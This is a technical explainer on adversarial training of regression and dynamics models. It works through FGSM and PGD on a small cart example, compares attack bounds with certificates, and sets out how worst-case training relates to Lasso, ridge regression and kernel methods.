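# Adversarial training of regression and dynamics models: worst-case objectives, perturbation sizes and the cost in accuracy

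## Regression models, dynamics models and worst-case perturbations

Regression is the task of predicting one or more numbers from measured inputs, such as a house's price from its floor area and location, or a car's position two seconds ahead from its recent path. A regression model is a function with adjustable parameters, written θ, and training adjusts them until the predictions lie close to recorded outcomes. The usual measure of closeness is the squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. Before each parameter update, adversarial training searches for a small change to the input that makes the error as large as possible. The update then reduces the error at the altered input.

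A dynamics model is a regression model whose output is the next state of a system. For a cart on a straight track, the state *s* consists of the cart's position and velocity, the action *a* is the motor's push, and the model *f*(*s*, *a*) estimates *s′*, the position and velocity one time step later. In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks of this kind for simulated swimming and walking robots, starting with data from random actions. They trained the networks to predict the change from *s* to *s′* because consecutive states are so similar that the action's effect is hard to learn from *s′* itself. They also divided each quantity by its standard deviation, so that positions and velocities had equal weight in the loss, and added a little random noise to the data for robustness.

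When the only observations are camera images, a second network, the encoder, turns each image into a feature vector. A dynamics model that works on these vectors is called a latent world model.

### The ordinary and the worst-case objective

Ordinary training of a dynamics model solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')} \, \| f_\theta(s,a) - s' \|_2^2 ,$$

and adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon_s,\; \|\delta_a\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a} \| f_\theta(s+\delta_s,\, a+\delta_a) - s' \|_2^2 \Big] .$$

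𝔼 is the average over recorded triples (*s*, *a*, *s′*), and the squared double bars denote the sum of squared errors over all coordinates of the state. In the second formula, δₛ is a change to the state and δₐ a change to the action. The perturbation radii εₛ and εₐ are the largest sizes these changes may have. The inner maximum is the largest error that any allowed pair of changes can cause with the current parameters, and the outer minimum is taken over the parameters to make that error as small as possible.

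Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) applied this objective to latent world models in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, using feature vectors in place of *s*. State and action need separate radii because they have different units, and they derive each radius from a standard deviation in the data. The recorded *s′* is still treated as the correct answer after the input is perturbed, which is called using a fixed target.

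When both radii are zero, the second objective becomes the first. The clean error is the error on unperturbed inputs, and the adversarial error is the error under the worst allowed perturbation. The adversarial error can never be smaller than the clean error, because leaving the input unchanged is an allowed perturbation. In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang (2025) derived the lowest adversarial error that any estimation method can achieve when the true relation is smooth and the data are finite. It is the sum of the ordinary error rate and a term that grows with the radius. Below a critical radius, the adversarial error has the same order of magnitude as the clean error. Above it, the perturbation term is the larger of the two. The critical radius tends to zero as the amount of data grows, so with plentiful data even a small perturbation can account for most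 of the error.

### What changes between classification and regression

The method comes from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that changing each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, could change the label a network gave to a photograph. They also trained networks on images altered in this way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then made the min-max problem central to the subject, using a classification loss in place of the squared error in the formulas above. Their network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, labelled 46% of the images correctly under a strong attack.

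Regression models have no decision boundary, the surface in input space where a classifier's predicted label changes, so a perturbation can't be judged by whether it crosses one. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, make this point about image reconstruction and conclude that results based on distance to a boundary do not carry over. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) therefore defines an adversarial example as the point within the radius at which the output deviates most. Regression errors vary in size, and whether a deviation of, say, two centimetres matters depends on how the prediction is used.

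In regression and dynamics models, perturbing the input can change the correct answer. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a cart that starts ten centimetres further along the track also ends up about ten centimetres further along. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, tested attacks on models of house prices, the location of CT slices and several other quantities. They stress that a regression output has to change with its input, and they concede in a footnote that keeping the recorded outcome for a perturbed input is a simplification.

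### Two ways to measure a perturbation

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. Suppose that, after rescaling, a perturbation adds 0.3 to the cart's position and 0.4 to its velocity. The maximum norm is the largest single change, here 0.4. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. With a radius of 0.4, this perturbation is allowed under the maximum norm, where the allowed set is a square, but not under the Euclidean norm, where the set is a disc.

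The corner of the square, a change of 0.4 in both coordinates, has a Euclidean length of 0.57. With a hundred coordinates, the corresponding length is 4. For an image or a long feature vector, the same radius therefore allows much larger changes under the maximum norm than under the Euclidean norm, so radii from studies that use different norms can't be compared directly. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness of their networks to this growth with the number of inputs. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average magnitude *m*, changing every input by ε can move the output by ε*mn*. With a thousand inputs and weights of 0.01, changing each input by 0.1 can move the output by 1.

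The maximum norm suits a set of sensors that can each be off by up to a fixed amount. Krainovic and colleagues use the Euclidean norm, which limits the total energy of the disturbance but not how it is distributed over the pixels.

### FGSM and PGD on a small example

The two standard attacks both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the error changes as each input coordinate increases. In a simplified version of the cart example, the input is only the velocity *v* and the push *a*. The recorded input is *v* = 1.0 and *a* = 0, and the recorded next velocity is 0.9, because friction slows the cart. Suppose training has produced the model *f*(*v*, *a*) = *v* + *a* − 2*a*², whose quadratic term does not match the behaviour of any real cart. The model predicts 1.0, so the clean squared error is 0.01. The perturbation radius is 0.1 for the velocity and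 0.4 for the push.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big) .$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the recorded outcome and *L* the loss. For the squared error, each entry of the gradient is twice the residual (prediction minus outcome) times the model's slope in that coordinate. The residual is 0.1 and both slopes are 1, so both entries are 0.2. FGSM uses only their signs, which are positive, so it raises each coordinate by its full radius, to *v* = 1.1 and *a* = 0.4. The model predicts 1.18 there, and the squared error is 0.078.

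Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, computes a new gradient after each one, and moves any coordinate that has left its range back to the edge. With steps of 0.1, the first step leads to *v* = 1.1 and *a* = 0.1, where the error happens to be 0.078 again. The second step would raise the velocity to 1.2, so the projection returns it to 1.1. The push rises to 0.2 and the error to 0.102. The third step raises the push to 0.3, past the top of the bend at 0.25. The gradient changes sign there, so further steps only move the push back and forth between 0.2 and 0.3.

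The gradient of the squared error has the residual as a factor, so it is zero at any record that the model fits perfectly, and FGSM has no direction to follow. Starting from a random perturbation, as Agrawal and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

Adversarial training runs the attack on each batch of records and updates the parameters using the altered inputs. Agrawal and colleagues count twice as many backward passes (gradient computations through the network) for FGSM as for ordinary training, and *K* + 1 times as many for PGD with *K* steps.

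### Attacks give a floor, certificates a ceiling

Neither attack found the worst input in the example, which is *v* = 0.9 and *a* = −0.4. There the model predicts 0.18 instead of the recorded 0.9, and the squared error is 0.518, five times what PGD reached. The prediction at the recorded input was slightly too high, so both attacks followed the gradient towards even higher predictions. A PGD run that starts from a perturbation of −0.1 does reach the worst input.

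An attack finds one bad input, which proves that the worst error is at least that large but doesn't rule out larger errors elsewhere in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that PGD gets close to the worst case on those classifiers, though they acknowledge that isolated maxima with higher loss may exist.

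A certificate proves an upper bound on the error that holds for every allowed input. One way to get this bound is to bound the model's slopes. Within the two ranges, the prediction changes by 1 per unit of velocity and by at most 2.6 per unit of push, so it can move by no more than 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.14. Adding the original residual of 0.1 gives an error of at most 1.24, or a squared error of at most 1.54. Nguyen and Raff give the general rule that if the output never changes by more than *K* times the size of the input change, no attack can shift the prediction by more than *K* times the radius.

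| Source of the figure | Velocity, push | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded input | 1.0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| FGSM | 1.1, 0.4 | 1.18 | 0.078 |
| PGD | 1.1, 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.102 |
| True worst case | 0.9, −0.4 | 0.18 | 0.518 |
| Certificate from slopes | any allowed input | – | at most 1.54 |

For large networks, useful slope bounds are hard to get. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, replace the model by its average prediction under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If *C* is the variance of the original model's predictions under that noise, the averaged prediction stays within a tolerance τ of its unperturbed value for every perturbation of Euclidean size below

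$$R = \sigma \sqrt{\log\left(1 + \tau^2 / C\right)} .$$

For instance, *R* is about 0.83σ when τ² equals *C*. In practice *C* is estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability. It covers only the stability of the prediction, so a model that is consistently wrong can satisfy it. Adding the clean absolute error to τ gives a bound on the absolute error.

The gap between the lower bound from an attack and the certified upper bound on worst-case error can be wide. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) explain that computing the exact inner maximum is infeasible for neural networks, and they warn that even strong attacks may substantially underestimate the true worst-case error. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that certified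 bounds were very loose for networks with ordinary or adversarial training and much tighter for networks trained for certification. On CIFAR10, De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that certified training gave clean error up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training. Both comparisons concern classifiers, but the two bounds work the same way in regression, where an adversarial error measured with PGD is a lower bound on the worst-case error.

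### Three reasons to train against the worst case

A worst-case perturbation can come from an attacker. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) gives the example of a seller who supplies false details about a property to obtain a higher valuation. An attacker could similarly tamper with a robot's camera image. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four controllers that use learned world models, testing them on 20 simulated tasks. The attacks used FGSM and PGD within a maximum-norm radius, with full knowledge of the networks. Attacks on the predicted dynamics could do as much damage as attacks aimed directly at the choice of action, and cleaning the images beforehand helped little once the attack accounted for it.

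Sensor and actuator errors are not adversarial. A position sensor may be off by a centimetre, and a motor may deliver slightly less force than the controller requested. If such errors stay within the perturbation radius, the adversarial error bounds their effect on the model's error, whatever their pattern. The bound is pessimistic, though, because independent random errors partly cancel. For the same reason, training with random noise protects poorly against adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained with random pixel noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images, against about 18% for a network with adversarial training.

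The remaining reason applies only to dynamics models. A planner uses the model to find actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal, so it also favours actions whose outcomes the model wrongly predicts to be close to the goal. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on a ball in a maze. With gradient-based planning, which improves the actions by gradient descent on the predicted outcome, the predicted distance to the goal fell but the real distance in the simulator did not. The cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them, showed practically no such gap in the same test.

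Longer search does reduce success on some tasks, however. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed CEM's plan after every round of its search. On the maze task, they too found no harm from longer search. On a task called Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. These were single searches without replanning along the way, and part of the problem came from position labels that disagreed with the images in the training data.

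Unlike the other two threats, a planner has no natural radius. It may choose actions far from any in the data, and limiting them to the recorded range only partly helps. On Wall, among problems that had been solved at some point, the limit reduced the share that the final plan failed from 52% to 37%. On another task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16% because the search combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

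## Linear regression, where the worst-case loss can be solved exactly

A linear regression model predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs, *w*ᵀ*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₚ*x*ₚ. Its slopes are the same at every input, so the lower bound from the best attack and the upper bound from a certificate are equal, and a short formula gives the worst error within the perturbation radius. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to work out which weights adversarial training produces and how they depend on the radius.

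### The worst squared error for one record

At a recorded input *x* with outcome *y*, the residual is *r* = *w*ᵀ*x* − *y*. A perturbation δ changes the prediction by *w*ᵀδ, so the residual becomes *r* + *w*ᵀδ. The dual norm of the weights, ‖*w*‖∗, is the largest value that *w*ᵀδ can take for a perturbation of size 1. Within a radius ε the prediction can therefore move by up to ε‖*w*‖∗ in either direction. The worst perturbation moves it further in the direction in which it is already wrong:

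$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big( w^\top (x+\delta) - y \big)^2 = \big( |r| + \epsilon \|w\|_* \big)^2 .$$

Under the maximum norm, each input can move by the full ε in whichever direction, given its weight, increases the error. The dual norm is then the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute weights. Under the Euclidean norm, the worst perturbation is parallel to *w*, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of *w*.

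With weights *w* = (3, −1), input *x* = (2, 1) and outcome *y* = 4, the model predicts 5, so the residual is 1. For a maximum-norm radius of 0.1, the formula gives a worst-case error of 1 + 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 1.4, and a squared error of 1.96. This error occurs at the input (2.1, 0.9), where the model predicts 5.4. For a Euclidean radius of 0.1, the worst-case error is 1 + 0.1 × √10 ≈ 1.32, and the squared error is about 1.73.

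For linear regression, FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation under the maximum norm in a single step, because the sign of each gradient component is the sign of the corresponding weight times the sign of the residual. When the residual is zero, the gradient is also zero, so FGSM has no perturbation direction, but the formula still holds and gives a worst-case loss of ε²‖*w*‖∗².

Adversarial training of a linear model thus minimises the average of these expressions over the *n* records:

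$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( |w^\top x_i - y_i| + \epsilon \|w\|_* \big)^2 .$$

This function has no inner maximum and is convex, so a standard solver finds the global minimum. Ribeiro and colleagues also extended the formula from the squared error to any convex loss on a single predicted number. The worst case then lies at one of two predictions, *w*ᵀ*x* + ε‖*w*‖∗ or *w*ᵀ*x* − ε‖*w*‖∗.

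### A linear dynamics model with two radii

Suppose a linear dynamics model predicts one coordinate of the next state as *w*ₛᵀ*s* + *w*ₐᵀ*a*, with maximum-norm radii εₛ for the state and εₐ for the action. The two perturbations do not restrict each other, so their largest effects add up:

$$\max_{\|\delta_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon_s,\; \|\delta_a\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a} (\text{error})^2 = \big( |r| + \epsilon_s \|w_s\|_1 + \epsilon_a \|w_a\|_1 \big)^2 .$$

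If a model predicts a cart's next velocity as 0.9 times its current velocity plus 0.5 times the push, perturbation radii of 0.1 for the velocity and 0.4 for the push increase the worst-case absolute error by 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.29. A residual of 0.02 therefore becomes a worst-case error of 0.31. Dividing each input by its radius and then using a single radius of 1 gives the same result, so choosing the units is equivalent to choosing the radii.

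In this example, the fixed target also means that even the cart's real response to a harder push counts as error. Each unit of action weight is penalised four times as heavily as a unit of state weight, so training with these radii favours models that underestimate the motor's effect.

### Vector outputs and nonlinear models

A full dynamics model predicts all coordinates of the next state at once, and the perturbation that is worst for one coordinate may be harmless for another. Consider a cart on a spring whose next position is *p* + *v* and whose next velocity is *v* − *p*, with a radius of 0.1 for both inputs and no residual at the recorded input. Applied to each output separately, the formula gives a worst squared error of 0.04, or 0.08 in total. But *p* and *v* must change in the same direction to shift the position by 0.2 and in opposite directions to shift the velocity by 0.2. No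 single perturbation can do both, and the true worst total is 0.04.

Adding the separate worst cases still gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the bound is loose. The exact maximum lies at a corner of the allowed box, and the number of corners doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs give about a million corners, and the feature vectors of a latent world model have far more than twenty entries.

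For a nonlinear model, the slopes change within the allowed set. In the earlier cart example with the quadratic term, both slopes are 1 at the recorded input and the residual is 0.1. The linear formula with those slopes gives (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4)² = 0.36, but the true worst squared error is 0.518. In general, the formula gives neither a lower nor an upper bound for a nonlinear model, so training has to use attacks such as PGD instead.

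### Lasso and ridge regression

Multiplying out the square shows what the worst-case objective adds to ordinary least squares:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; 2\epsilon \|w\|_* \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i| \;+\; \epsilon^2 \|w\|_*^2 .$$

The first term is the clean error, and the other two penalise large weights. Statisticians have long used such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, a practice called regularization. Lasso adds λ‖*w*‖₁ to the mean squared error, where the user chooses the penalty strength λ, and sets many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression adds λ‖*w*‖₂² instead and shrinks all weights without removing any.

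Maximum-norm adversarial training resembles Lasso, and the Euclidean version resembles ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the resemblance is exact when the inputs have mean zero, the outcomes are positive, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its outcome in absolute value. Every solution of maximum-norm adversarial training is then also a Lasso solution for some λ, although no formula converts ε into λ. For inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, the match is approximate and improves with the number of records.

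One experiment compared the methods on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, with ten inputs such as age, body mass index and blood pressure, and a measure of disease progression as the outcome. As the penalty grew, the ten weights under maximum-norm adversarial training followed almost the same curves as under Lasso, even where the conditions for exact equivalence did not hold. Some weights became exactly zero under both methods. The experiment did not compare prediction errors, but models with nearly the same weights make nearly the same predictions.

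The Euclidean version differed at large radii from ridge regression, whose weights shrink gradually and never quite reach zero. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) found on the same data that all ten adversarially trained weights dropped to zero together at a radius of about 0.3.

### Disturbing rows or columns of the data

Robust optimization researchers connected worst-case disturbances to regularization before adversarial training existed. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) traces the connection to El Ghaoui and Lebret, who studied least squares with an uncertain data matrix. Let *X* be the data matrix, with one row per record and one column per input. Robust regression minimizes the largest value of ‖(*X* + Δ)*w* − *y*‖₂ over an allowed set of disturbance matrices Δ. The shape of this set determines the regularization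 penalty.

In adversarial training the set limits each row of Δ, so every record has the same radius. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, limited each column instead. The disturbance to input *j*, taken over all records together, has a Euclidean length of at most *c*ⱼ. They proved that

$$\max_{\Delta} \|(X+\Delta)w - y\|_2 = \|Xw - y\|_2 + \sum_j c_j |w_j| .$$

The triangle inequality shows that the left side cannot be larger. To reach equality, the adversary makes each column of the disturbance parallel to the vector of residuals, with its sign chosen to increase the residuals. When all columns have the same limit *c*, minimising the right side is equivalent to square-root Lasso, which minimises the root mean squared error plus λ‖*w*‖₁, with λ = *c*/√*n*. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) restates another result of Xu and colleagues, that every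 penalty weight in square-root Lasso has a counterpart in ordinary Lasso that gives the same solutions, and vice versa.

The column limits give the penalty a physical meaning, because a laboratory that knows how imprecisely it measures each input can derive *c*ⱼ from that imprecision. Xu and colleagues also use the robust view to explain why Lasso removes inputs. In their explanation, an input keeps a nonzero weight only if it remains relevant under every allowed disturbance. If the set limits the Euclidean length of the whole matrix Δ instead, the penalty becomes the Euclidean norm of the weights.

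Row and column limits differ in how the disturbance is shared among the records. Under a column limit, records with large residuals receive most of it. Suppose two records have residuals of 3 and 4, and the model has one input with weight 1. A column limit of 1 raises the length of the residual vector from 5 to 6. A row limit of 0.71 for each record allows a disturbance of the same total length, but raises the length of the residual vector to 5.99. For residuals of 0 and 5, the column limit again gives 6, but the row limit gives only 5.75.

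Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, placed both methods in one family. Record *i* receives its own radius *t*ᵢ, and the adversary may choose these radii as long as

$$\Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_i t_i^{\,q} \Big)^{1/q} \le \epsilon .$$

With *q* = 2 the result is square-root Lasso. As *q* grows, large individual radii use up more of the total. In the limit every record has a radius of ε, which is adversarial training. Below *q* = 2 the worst case is infinite, because concentrating the disturbance increases the squared error faster than it uses up the total.

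### From an exact fit to zero weights

A single record shows why the weights can collapse abruptly. Let the outcome be 1 and let the input vector *x* have Euclidean length 1. The best weight vector points along *x*, since any other component adds to the norm without changing the prediction. So *w* = α*x*, and the square root of the worst-case loss is

$$|1-\alpha| + \epsilon |\alpha| .$$

Between α = 0 and α = 1 this is a straight line with slope −(1 − ε). At a radius of 0.9 the line falls, so the minimum is at α = 1, where the model fits the record exactly, and at a radius of 1.1 it rises, so the minimum is at α = 0. The only minimum is never strictly between 0 and 1, whatever the radius. Ridge regression on the same record gives α = 1/(1 + λ), so raising λ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers α only from 0.53 to 0.48.

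With many records, the radius at which the exact fit ends and the radius at which the weights reach zero are usually different. An exact fit to arbitrary outcomes requires more parameters than records, and infinitely many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly. For each of these the residuals are zero and the worst-case loss is ε²‖*w*‖∗², so the best of them is the minimum-norm interpolator, the one with the smallest dual norm. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that it solves the adversarial training problem for every radius up to

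$$\epsilon_{\text{fit}} = \frac{1}{n \, \max_i |\kappa_i|} ,$$

and for no larger radius. Here κᵢ is the rate at which the smallest possible norm falls when the model may miss record *i* by a small amount. Missing that record by *h* raises the average loss by 2ε‖*w*‖∗*h*/*n*, while the lower norm reduces it by 2ε²‖*w*‖∗|κᵢ|*h*. The exact fit remains best as long as ε|κᵢ| is at most 1/*n* for every record.

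At the other end, all weights are zero if and only if the radius is at least

$$\epsilon_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1} ,$$

where the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the perturbation. Under the maximum norm, this means multiplying each input by the outcome, summing over the records, and dividing the largest absolute sum by the sum of the absolute outcomes. At that radius, the adversary can cancel whatever the inputs reveal about the outcome. In the one-record example both thresholds equal 1, so the solution jumps from an exact fit straight to zero.

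Lasso and ridge regression approach the minimum-norm interpolator only as λ tends to zero. In simulations with 60 records and 200 inputs, their training error fell gradually as the penalty weakened, while that of the adversarially trained models dropped abruptly to zero once the radius fell to the computed threshold. So when a model has more parameters than records, adversarial training with a radius below the threshold does not prevent overfitting, because the model still fits all the noise in the training outcomes.

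Such a model can still be fairly robust. For any linear model, the square root of the adversarial error on new data exceeds the square root of the clean error by at most ε‖*w*‖∗. The minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest ‖*w*‖∗ of any linear model that fits the training data exactly, provided the norm it minimizes is the dual of the norm used to limit the attack. If it minimizes the Euclidean norm but the attack is limited in the maximum norm, the bound on the gap grows by a factor of √*p*, which is 100 for ten thousand inputs.

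### A radius that does not depend on the noise level

Suppose the outcomes are *y* = *Xw*ₜ + *e*, where *w*ₜ holds the true weights and *e* is noise. By chance, every input correlates a little with the noise, and regression turns these correlations into false weights. A penalty must outweigh the largest of these correlations, ‖*X*ᵀ*e*‖∞. For Lasso, the standard error bound requires λ > 3‖*X*ᵀ*e*‖∞/*n*. The required λ is therefore proportional to the noise level, which is unknown in practice.

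In adversarial training, the penalty on the weights already contains the mean absolute residual, which grows with the noise. The corresponding condition of Ribeiro and colleagues for the maximum norm is

$$\epsilon > 3 \, \frac{\|X^\top e\|_\infty}{\|e\|_1} ,$$

and doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and let no entry of *X* exceed *M* in size. With high probability, the numerator divided by *n* is then at most of order *M*σ√((log *p*)/*n*). Averaging over *n* independent noise terms produces the √*n*, and taking the largest of *p* correlations produces the logarithm. The denominator divided by *n* is close to 0.8σ, so σ cancels, and a radius proportional to

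$$M \sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}$$

satisfies the condition. For *M* = 1 and a thousand inputs, this expression is 0.083 with 1,000 records and 0.042 with 4,000.

When the condition holds, the predictions at the recorded inputs differ from the true noiseless values by at most

$$\frac{1}{n} \| X(\hat w - w_t) \|_2^2 \;\le\; 8 \epsilon \|w_t\|_1 \Big( \frac{1}{n}\|e\|_1 + 10 \epsilon \|w_t\|_1 \Big) .$$

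With the radius above, the right side shrinks in proportion to σ√((log *p*)/*n*), as it does for Lasso with a penalty weight based on the true σ. Noise still makes the predictions worse, but the user does not need to know its size. Stefansson and colleagues showed that the same kind of bound holds for their whole family of methods. The squared error falls as 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n* if few true weights are nonzero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated.

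This radius is chosen for clean accuracy and shrinks as data accumulate, unlike a radius that represents a sensor's tolerance or an attacker's reach. With enough records it must also exceed the interpolation threshold, because a model that fits the noise exactly cannot satisfy a bound that tends to zero.

### The wheat-genome experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their results on 504 lines of wheat, predicting a continuous trait from genetic differences. In the 2022 version of the experiment, they trained on 252 lines and tested on the other 252. They drew between 1,000 and 16,000 positions in the genome as inputs, so the model always had more parameters than training lines, and repeated each draw five times.

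With λ and the radius tuned by grid search, Lasso and maximum-norm adversarial training had clearly lower test error than the interpolator with the smallest 1-norm when there were 1,000 inputs. Their advantage shrank as the number of inputs grew, and with 16,000 all three methods performed about equally. In this setting, the exact fit that a very small radius produces therefore reduced accuracy with 1,000 inputs but hardly at all with 16,000.

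In 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues used the same data to test a radius fixed in advance. The true noise *e* is unknown, so they substituted a random Gaussian vector, which works because the scale cancels. The resulting model's test error was comparable to that of Lasso with a penalty weight chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which tries many values and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out parts of the training data.

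In their experiment, however, the theorem's factor of 3 proved too conservative, so they used 0.5 instead. Under the theory, choosing the radius does not require knowing the noise level, but it still requires choosing a constant, and the experiment does not establish that 0.5 would suit other datasets.

### Kernel models with perturbed features

The closed formula also holds for some nonlinear models if the adversary perturbs features instead of raw inputs. A kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖*x* − *x′*‖₂²), measures the similarity between two inputs. Every kernel corresponds to a fixed set of features φ(*x*), often infinitely many, whose inner products equal the kernel. A kernel model *f* is linear in these features and nonlinear in *x*. Its norm ‖*f*‖ is the length of its weight vector in feature space, and functions that vary sharply have a large norm. Kernel ridge regression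 adds λ‖*f*‖² to the mean squared error.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, add a perturbation *d* of length at most ε to φ(*x*). Because the prediction is linear in the features, the worst squared error is

$$\big( |f(x) - y| + \epsilon \|f\| \big)^2 .$$

The result is also an upper bound for input perturbations, because any change of the input that moves φ(*x*) by at most ε is among the allowed feature perturbations. Many feature perturbations, however, correspond to no input. For the Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, a feature radius of 0.1 covers input changes of Euclidean length up to 0.07. The input radii that Ribeiro and colleagues list for this kernel are larger because their derivation omits a square in the distance between features.

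The fitting procedure solves a sequence of kernel ridge regressions. Each round reweights the records, giving larger weights to those that the current function fits closely, and updates λ. The procedure usually converges within a few rounds.

The default radius is proportional to 1/√*n*. With this radius, the bound on the squared error of adversarial training at the recorded inputs is of order σ*R*/√*n*, where σ is the noise level and *R* is the norm of the true function. Kernel ridge regression has a bound of the same order only if λ is proportional to (σ/*R*)/√*n*, which requires knowing the ratio of noise to signal. If λ is proportional to 1/√*n* instead, its bound is of order (σ² + *R*²)/√*n*. For σ = 0.1 and *R* = 1, the factor in front of 1/√*n* is 0.1 for adversarial training and 1.01 for ridge regression with this second choice of λ.

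Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training at the default radius with kernel ridge regression on five datasets. They used cross-validation to choose both λ and γ for ridge regression, but only γ for the adversarial method. They also trained models with a fixed feature radius of 0.1. The scores below are *R*² values on test data, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. The attack changes each test input by up to 0.1 in the maximum norm.

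| Dataset | Ridge, clean | Default radius, clean | Radius 0.1, clean | Ridge, attacked | Default radius, attacked | Radius 0.1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution and mortality | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| US crime | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Wine quality | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
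| Age of abalone | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 | −0.16 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

On clean data, the default radius matches cross-validated ridge regression on all five datasets. The lead on the pollution data is too small to be meaningful, because that dataset covers only 60 locations and resampling changes both scores by much more than 0.02. Under attack, the default radius does better than ridge regression on all five.

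Ribeiro and colleagues also trained kernel models directly against input perturbations, using a gradient method. On the abalone data, these models scored no higher than −0.11 under the same attack. The researchers suggest that the feature version does better because it is easier to optimise. But the directly trained models barely differ from ridge regression in any column, so the gap may be due more to how that training was run than to a weakness of input perturbations in general.

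The default radius did less well on functions with jumps. In simulations with a smooth sine wave, the test errors of the adversarial method and cross-validated ridge regression fell at nearly the same rate as the number of records grew. With a square wave and a kernel suited to smooth functions (Matérn-5/2), ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of about 4.3 for ridge regression and 2.3 for the adversarial method. Cross-validation can weaken the penalty to fit a sharp function, but the default radius depends only on *n*.

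To protect against a known attack, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a radius proportional to the attack's size instead of one that shrinks as *n* grows. On the abalone data, the fixed radius of 0.1 raised the score under attack from 0.13 to 0.30 but lowered the clean score from 0.57 to 0.38. On the diabetes and crime data, it lowered both scores.

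## What robustness costs in linear models

On the abalone data in the previous section, a larger perturbation radius made predictions more accurate under attack and less accurate on clean inputs. For a linear model with Gaussian inputs, both effects follow from a formula.

### One input and one weight

Let the input *x* be standard normal and the outcome be *y* = *x* + *e*, where *e* is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The model predicts *wx*, so the true weight is 1. Its residual is normal with variance

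$$s^2 = (1-w)^2 + \sigma^2 ,$$

which is also the clean error. The average size of a normal residual is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 times its standard deviation. Averaging the exact worst-case loss from the previous section over *x* and *e* therefore gives the adversarial error

$$R(w) = s^2 + 2\epsilon |w| \, s \sqrt{2/\pi} + \epsilon^2 w^2 .$$

Without noise, every residual is zero at *w* = 1 and the adversarial error is ε². Lowering the weight by a small amount *h* reduces the last term by about 2ε²*h*, but it also creates residuals with an average size of 0.8*h*, which raise the middle term by about 2ε × 0.8*h*. The reduction is larger only if ε exceeds about 0.8 standard deviations of the input. Up to that radius, the true weight stays optimal and robustness does not reduce accuracy.

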